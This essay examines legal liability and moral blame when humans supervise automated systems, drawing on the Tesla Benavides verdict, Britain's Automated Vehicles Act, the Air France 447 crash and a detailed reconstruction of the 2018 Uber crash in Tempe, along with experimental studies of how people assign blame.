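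The verdict also offers little guidance on cases in which the driver is the victim. According to Marquette University Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most American states, a driver who was mainly to blame recovers nothing. With the same evidence and the same split of blame, Tesla would have owed McGee nothing for his own injuries. Blaming the driver had already worked for Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not at all to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

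### Immunity for the person in the seat

Criminal law can also single out the person in the driver's seat, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Britain intends to prevent this for cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person at the controls while such a car drives itself is a *user-in-charge* and commits no offence through the way it drives, for example if it runs a red light.

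The user-in-charge keeps several duties, the most important of which is to take over when the car issues a *transition demand*. Once the period for responding has ended, they are liable for the driving like anyone else and must drive as a careful and competent driver would. The immunity does not cover offences that concern the driver's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge has no protection. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car illegally parked, or tampering with it so that it drives itself where it should not.

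This immunity concerns crimes, not compensation. Under a 2018 Act, insurers compensate victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. An injured pedestrian therefore need not prove that the person in the seat was careless, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The 2024 Act requires an *authorised self-driving entity*, which may be the manufacturer, to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

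The immunity has not yet taken effect. The British government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027, and Highways News' *Self-driving vehicles* reports that the regulations should be in place from the second half of that year. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules on permits for driverless passenger services came into force earlier, in May 2026, and that from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless it can drive itself safely and legally. A driver in McGee's position would get no immunity under the Act, because his car needed constant supervision.

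The British scheme suits human abilities better than constant supervision does, because it does not expect anyone to watch attentively for hours while nothing happens. Its weak point is the transition demand. Porter and colleagues have doubts about takeovers in under ten seconds, so much depends on how long a response period the authorities require. A manufacturer would also have a reason to make its cars issue demands whenever the driving became difficult, because responsibility would then pass to the person in the seat just before a crash was most likely. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring demands to follow the conditions of the car's authorisation.

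Under a similar rule, the bank's loan officer could be blamed for a refusal only if the software had flagged it for her and left her time to review it. In all other cases, the bank would pay for the harm.

### Whether a required reviewer makes companies careful

A company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, up to the point where prevention costs more than the harm. Sharing liability with a reviewer weakens that reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road costs $100 per car and prevents an average of $200 of harm, so it is worth fitting. A carmaker that pays for all of the harm would fit the camera, because spending $100 saves it $200 in damages. A carmaker that expects to pay only a third would save about $67, so it would leave the camera out.

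In general, a precaution that costs *k* and prevents harm worth *h* is worthwhile when *k* < *h*, but a company that pays for a share *s* of the harm will take it only when *k* < *s* × *h*.

Punitive damages can correct or overcorrect this. Tesla's total bill in *Benavides* is about 1.9 times the compensatory damages for the whole harm. A company that paid that multiple whenever it lost would bear the full cost, on average, if it lost in slightly more than half of the cases. Awards on this scale would be too high if juries nearly always found against carmakers, and could be too low if most crashes led to no payment.

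The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that the verdict will make roads less safe. According to the brief, no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and a manufacturer that offered no driver assistance would never have faced a claim that it should have added more. The groups predict that companies will therefore drop useful safety features to avoid being sued. These groups represent companies and insurers that would have to pay such awards, so their prediction needs independent support. It also applies less to features that sell cars, since a manufacturer would lose customers by dropping them. Still, a rule under which adding one safety feature creates a duty to add several more could discourage some companies from adding the first.

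How much of the cost a company can shift depends on its relationship with the reviewer. If she is an employee, the company usually pays for her negligence. English law lets an employer recover the money from a careless employee, as the House of Lords held in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but insurers later agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. A bank that hires officers to confirm refusals therefore gains little protection against claims, although it can still discipline or dismiss the officers.

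A company can shift much more of the cost to a reviewer who does not work for it. Carmakers do not employ drivers, software producers do not employ the radiologists who use their products, and companies are usually not liable for the negligence of independent contractors. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, which suggests it expected the jury to put most of the blame on McGee or to award much less. The jury did put most of the blame on him, and without the punitive damages, going to trial would have cost Tesla less than settling.

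A legal requirement to have a reviewer can strengthen this defence, because the producer can argue that the law made someone else responsible for catching mistakes. The EU directive limits this argument. It exempts a producer from liability if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but a rule that a doctor must check the scans does not cause software to miss tumours. The radiologist's mistake also does not reduce what the producer owes the patient, so the producer has a reason to give her a useful display.

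If companies had to pay for all the harm their automated systems cause, a law requiring a human reviewer would make them little more careful. A hospital that owed full compensation for every avoidable injury would pay a radiologist £60,000 a year to prevent £100,000 of harm. If she prevented only £20,000 of harm, the hospital would not employ her, and a law forcing it to do so would waste £40,000, unless patients wanted a person there for some other reason.

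But many of the harms from automated decisions cost companies almost nothing. A bank that wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant loses some interest, even though the refusal may cause her to lose her home. She will often have no claim worth the expense of suing, so liability gives the bank little reason to check her application more carefully. For decisions like that, a legal duty to have a reviewer who can see and reverse mistakes may be the stronger incentive, provided that a regulator checks whether the reviewer can do so.

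## When the nearest human takes the blame

Organisations usually pay when a supervised system injures somebody, but the person closest to the machine is often the one publicly blamed, dismissed or prosecuted. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people wrongly attribute an automated system's failures to a human who had little control over it. She calls that human a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, whereas this human takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

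The idea grew out of research on aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, studied the history of autopilots and found that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as automation took over more of the work humans did. Elish's later paper is based on two accidents, only one of which involved an aircraft.

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to France when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots, without the usual automatic protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling after a stall warning sounded, although the remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became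 valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots' role. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces part of the problem to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

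Her other case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water. No instrument showed them the level directly, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that headlines about "human error" referred to their errors and not to those of the people who had designed the control room or put off repairs.

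Some accidents produce no crumple zone. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about them almost two years after the first, by which time investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden and highly publicised accidents.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle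 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that the object will stay still or drive along the next lane | Looks down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle, with the same two predictions | Looks down |
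| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer around her, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Chiodo and colleagues write that the system first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact. According to the board's data, the system was still set to steer past her at that point and detected the emergency only at 1.2 seconds.

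Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although its operators routinely encountered them. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. The one-second suppression was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms, and the operator got no alert when it began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not just to reduce the severity of the impact.

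Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, although Uber prohibited operators from using phones. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The board found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force.

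Uber had removed several other protections. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was in control because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. It gave the remaining operator a tablet for making notes, which replaced part of the second operator's work but not the second pair of eyes on the road.

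Uber filmed its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

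Arizona required very little of Uber. On 1 March 2018, the governor ordered companies testing empty cars to declare that the cars met federal standards and could stop safely if the system failed. Arizona had no process for verifying these declarations, and companies with a person in the car did not have to make them at all, so Uber made none.

The board concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. The board does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages, so "probable cause" does not mean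 that Vasquez was more at fault than Uber.

### What happened to the operator, the company and the family

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completes probation. The prosecutor said Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee.

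Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber. Arizona's governor stopped the company from testing self-driving cars in the state, and Uber laid off Vasquez when it closed its Tempe operation. The company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash, on undisclosed terms.

Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez, and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any form. They are right about criminal liability, but the settlement contradicts their account of civil liability, at least for the husband and daughter. Uber settled with them, though a settlement is not a court's finding of liability. Even a lawsuit over Vasquez's inattention would normally have been a claim against Uber as well, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The governor's ban was also a public consequence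 for Uber, though mild compared with a criminal conviction.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Observers pay some attention to whether a person was involved in a decision, but much less to how. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, describes a study in which 260 people read about a hospital whose triage software misclassified a patient, who died as a result. In one version a nurse had to authorise the software's decisions, in another the nurse could intervene, and in a third the software worked alone. Participants rated the responsibility of the software, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

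The nurse's ratings were very similar in the first two versions. Both differed from the version without human involvement by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large gap, presumably because participants blamed the nurse less for a decision the software made alone. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed when the software worked alone, though by less, while ratings of the software hardly changed. The distinction between a gate and a switch made almost no difference to these participants, although Baum and Laux regard it as fundamental.

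A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. This affected participants' ratings of the IT staff and the board, but had no detectable effect on their ratings of the nurse. The researchers call the effect on the IT staff and the board pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings, respectively. The result fits Elish's view that a badly designed system does little to excuse the person nearest to it, but does not prove it, because a system can fail these conditions without taking power away from the nurse.

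In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as both did in Tempe, participants blamed the human more.

Mock jurors judge radiologists more harshly if an AI system found what they missed. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to consider a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, compared with 56 per cent when the radiologist had used no AI and 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too.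 Fewer sided with the patient when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

Some of this extra blame is reasonable, because a warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But a radiologist who expects to be sued for ignoring the AI has a reason to agree with it even when it is wrong. The hospital would then lose the independent judgement it employs her for.

People who supervise seem to pay more attention to their own lack of choice. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six actions each time, but the software made six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one available action then felt less responsible than those in the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another.

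The participants with one action also made the most accurate decisions, because before the last emergency the software always left the right action available. They could reject the action offered, but did so in only about 3 per cent of cases. A set-up in which a person can only accept or reject may therefore be the safest when the machine is reliable, but it may still leave that person feeling that the outcome has little to do with them. The paper's abstract reports that losing choices did not change how people judged the AI, but its results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

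These studies suggest that blame only roughly matches control. Observers blamed the nurse about equally in two different roles, while overseers felt less responsible when they had no real choice. But Douer and Meyer's factory inspectors rated another person in their position much as they rated themselves, which is evidence against a general gap between how observers and overseers judge responsibility, at least where nobody is harmed. To settle whether there is a gap, researchers would have to ask both groups about the same accident.

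### When the operator is at fault

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She was a trivial monitor in the classification of Chiodo and colleagues, able to stop the software but not to change its reasoning. That label understates her power, because stopping the car was what the situation required. She had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she knew she was not allowed to use her phone. She therefore comes close to meeting the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility. The Air France pilots have a much better excuse, because they were trying to save their aircraft while its warnings misled them.

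Chiodo and colleagues call Vasquez a scapegoat, but they make an exception for operators who are provably malicious or seriously negligent. Watching a television show while supervising an experimental car could well be serious negligence. They add that designers must provide safeguards even against such operators, which is a good reason to blame Uber as well, but not to excuse Vasquez.

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same crash. An attentive operator would probably have prevented this one or made it less severe, and according to Volvo's simulations, the car's original brakes would have done so too. Vasquez can be fully to blame for looking away while Uber's managers are fully to blame for relying on one unsupervised person. On this view, the outcome is unfair because nobody who designed or managed the test had to answer in court for their part in it, not because a court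 punished Vasquez. Bruce Landsberg, the safety board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable", and that foreseeability counts against the people who designed and managed the test as well as against Vasquez.

Safety engineers often go further and avoid blaming operators at all. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that investigators should generally assume operators act in good faith and use their best judgement with the information they have. They point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so looking for a failed component can hide the real problem. This advice is sound for finding causes, and it suits the Air France pilots, but it is too generous as a rule for assigning blame. It would also excuse the Uber engineers who switched off Volvo's automatic braking for a technical reason that seemed good to them.

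Shared blame can also make everybody less careful. An operator who expects her employer to take most of the blame has less reason to watch the road, and engineers who count on her have less reason to make the car brake. Chiodo and colleagues call this "two-way deferral", and something like it happened in Tempe even though Vasquez could expect no leniency from Uber. The company could dismiss operators for using their phones, but it checked so rarely that the threat did little to deter them. A better arrangement would have given each side a separate duty and checked both, with Vasquez responsible for her attention and the managers for the brakes, the staffing and the supervision of operators.

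### Testing the remedies on the Uber case

Elish wants regulators to examine the whole system of people and machines, not just the software. For self-driving cars, MIT Technology Review reports, this would mean asking whether the safety driver's job is reasonable. Chiodo and colleagues similarly recommend, as one of their six suggestions, matching what the set-up expects of people to what they can do.

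This suggestion fits the Uber case best. The company expected one person to watch a car that nearly always drove well, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The safety board says research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue among the failures in this case, but the board found no evidence that Vasquez was tired. Shorter shifts alone would therefore probably not have saved Herzberg. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance would have set it off more than twenty minutes before the crash.

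Chiodo and colleagues also advise companies to integrate the human fully rather than add one to an existing process. Uber's software depended on its operator in an emergency, yet it waited one second before alerting her. An immediate alarm would have given Vasquez 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2. That would probably still have been too late. She had needed three seconds to take the wheel after an alert earlier in the trip, and full braking had to begin about two seconds before impact to stop the car in time. It would have been better to leave Volvo's automatic braking on, which Uber later managed by changing its radar frequency and settling which system had priority.

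The advice to define the type of set-up, and to aim for more than trivial monitoring, is only partly useful here. A written definition might have alerted somebody that the software would do nothing for one second in an emergency, and that the operator would act in that second only if she had already noticed the danger. But asking her real questions would not have helped. If the tablet had prompted Vasquez to say whether the object ahead was a bicycle or a vehicle, she would have had to look away from the road to answer. When a decision takes a second or two, a person needs a working brake far more than questions from the system.

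The suggested regulatory guidelines for different set-ups would have helped only if they covered more than what the human can do. Vasquez already had the power to take over, so Uber's arrangement would have met a rule that required only this power. The safety board's more specific recommendations to Arizona would require companies to apply for permission to test, explain how they will deal with inattentive operators and prevent crashes when operators fail, and wait for a group of experts to evaluate the plan. The experts could have questioned Uber about the missing second operator and the recordings that nobody watched.

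Another of the six suggestions is to take measures to stop people from becoming moral crumple zones, but it doesn't specify any. One possible measure is legal immunity for the person in the driver's seat, but the British version would not have covered Vasquez because it applies only to cars that don't need constant supervision. Monitoring operators is more promising, provided that somebody acts on the results. After the crash, the recording of Vasquez's glances provided evidence that she had been inattentive. If a supervisor had watched a few of her recordings before then, Vasquez might have lost her job but avoided a conviction, and Herzberg might not have been killed.

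The remaining suggestion is to understand the trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it to somebody. It has little bearing on the Tempe crash, where the data showed what both the system and the operator were doing to within a fraction of a second. That was good enough to explain the crash and to trace the company's part in it as well as the operator's, but prosecutors charged only the operator.
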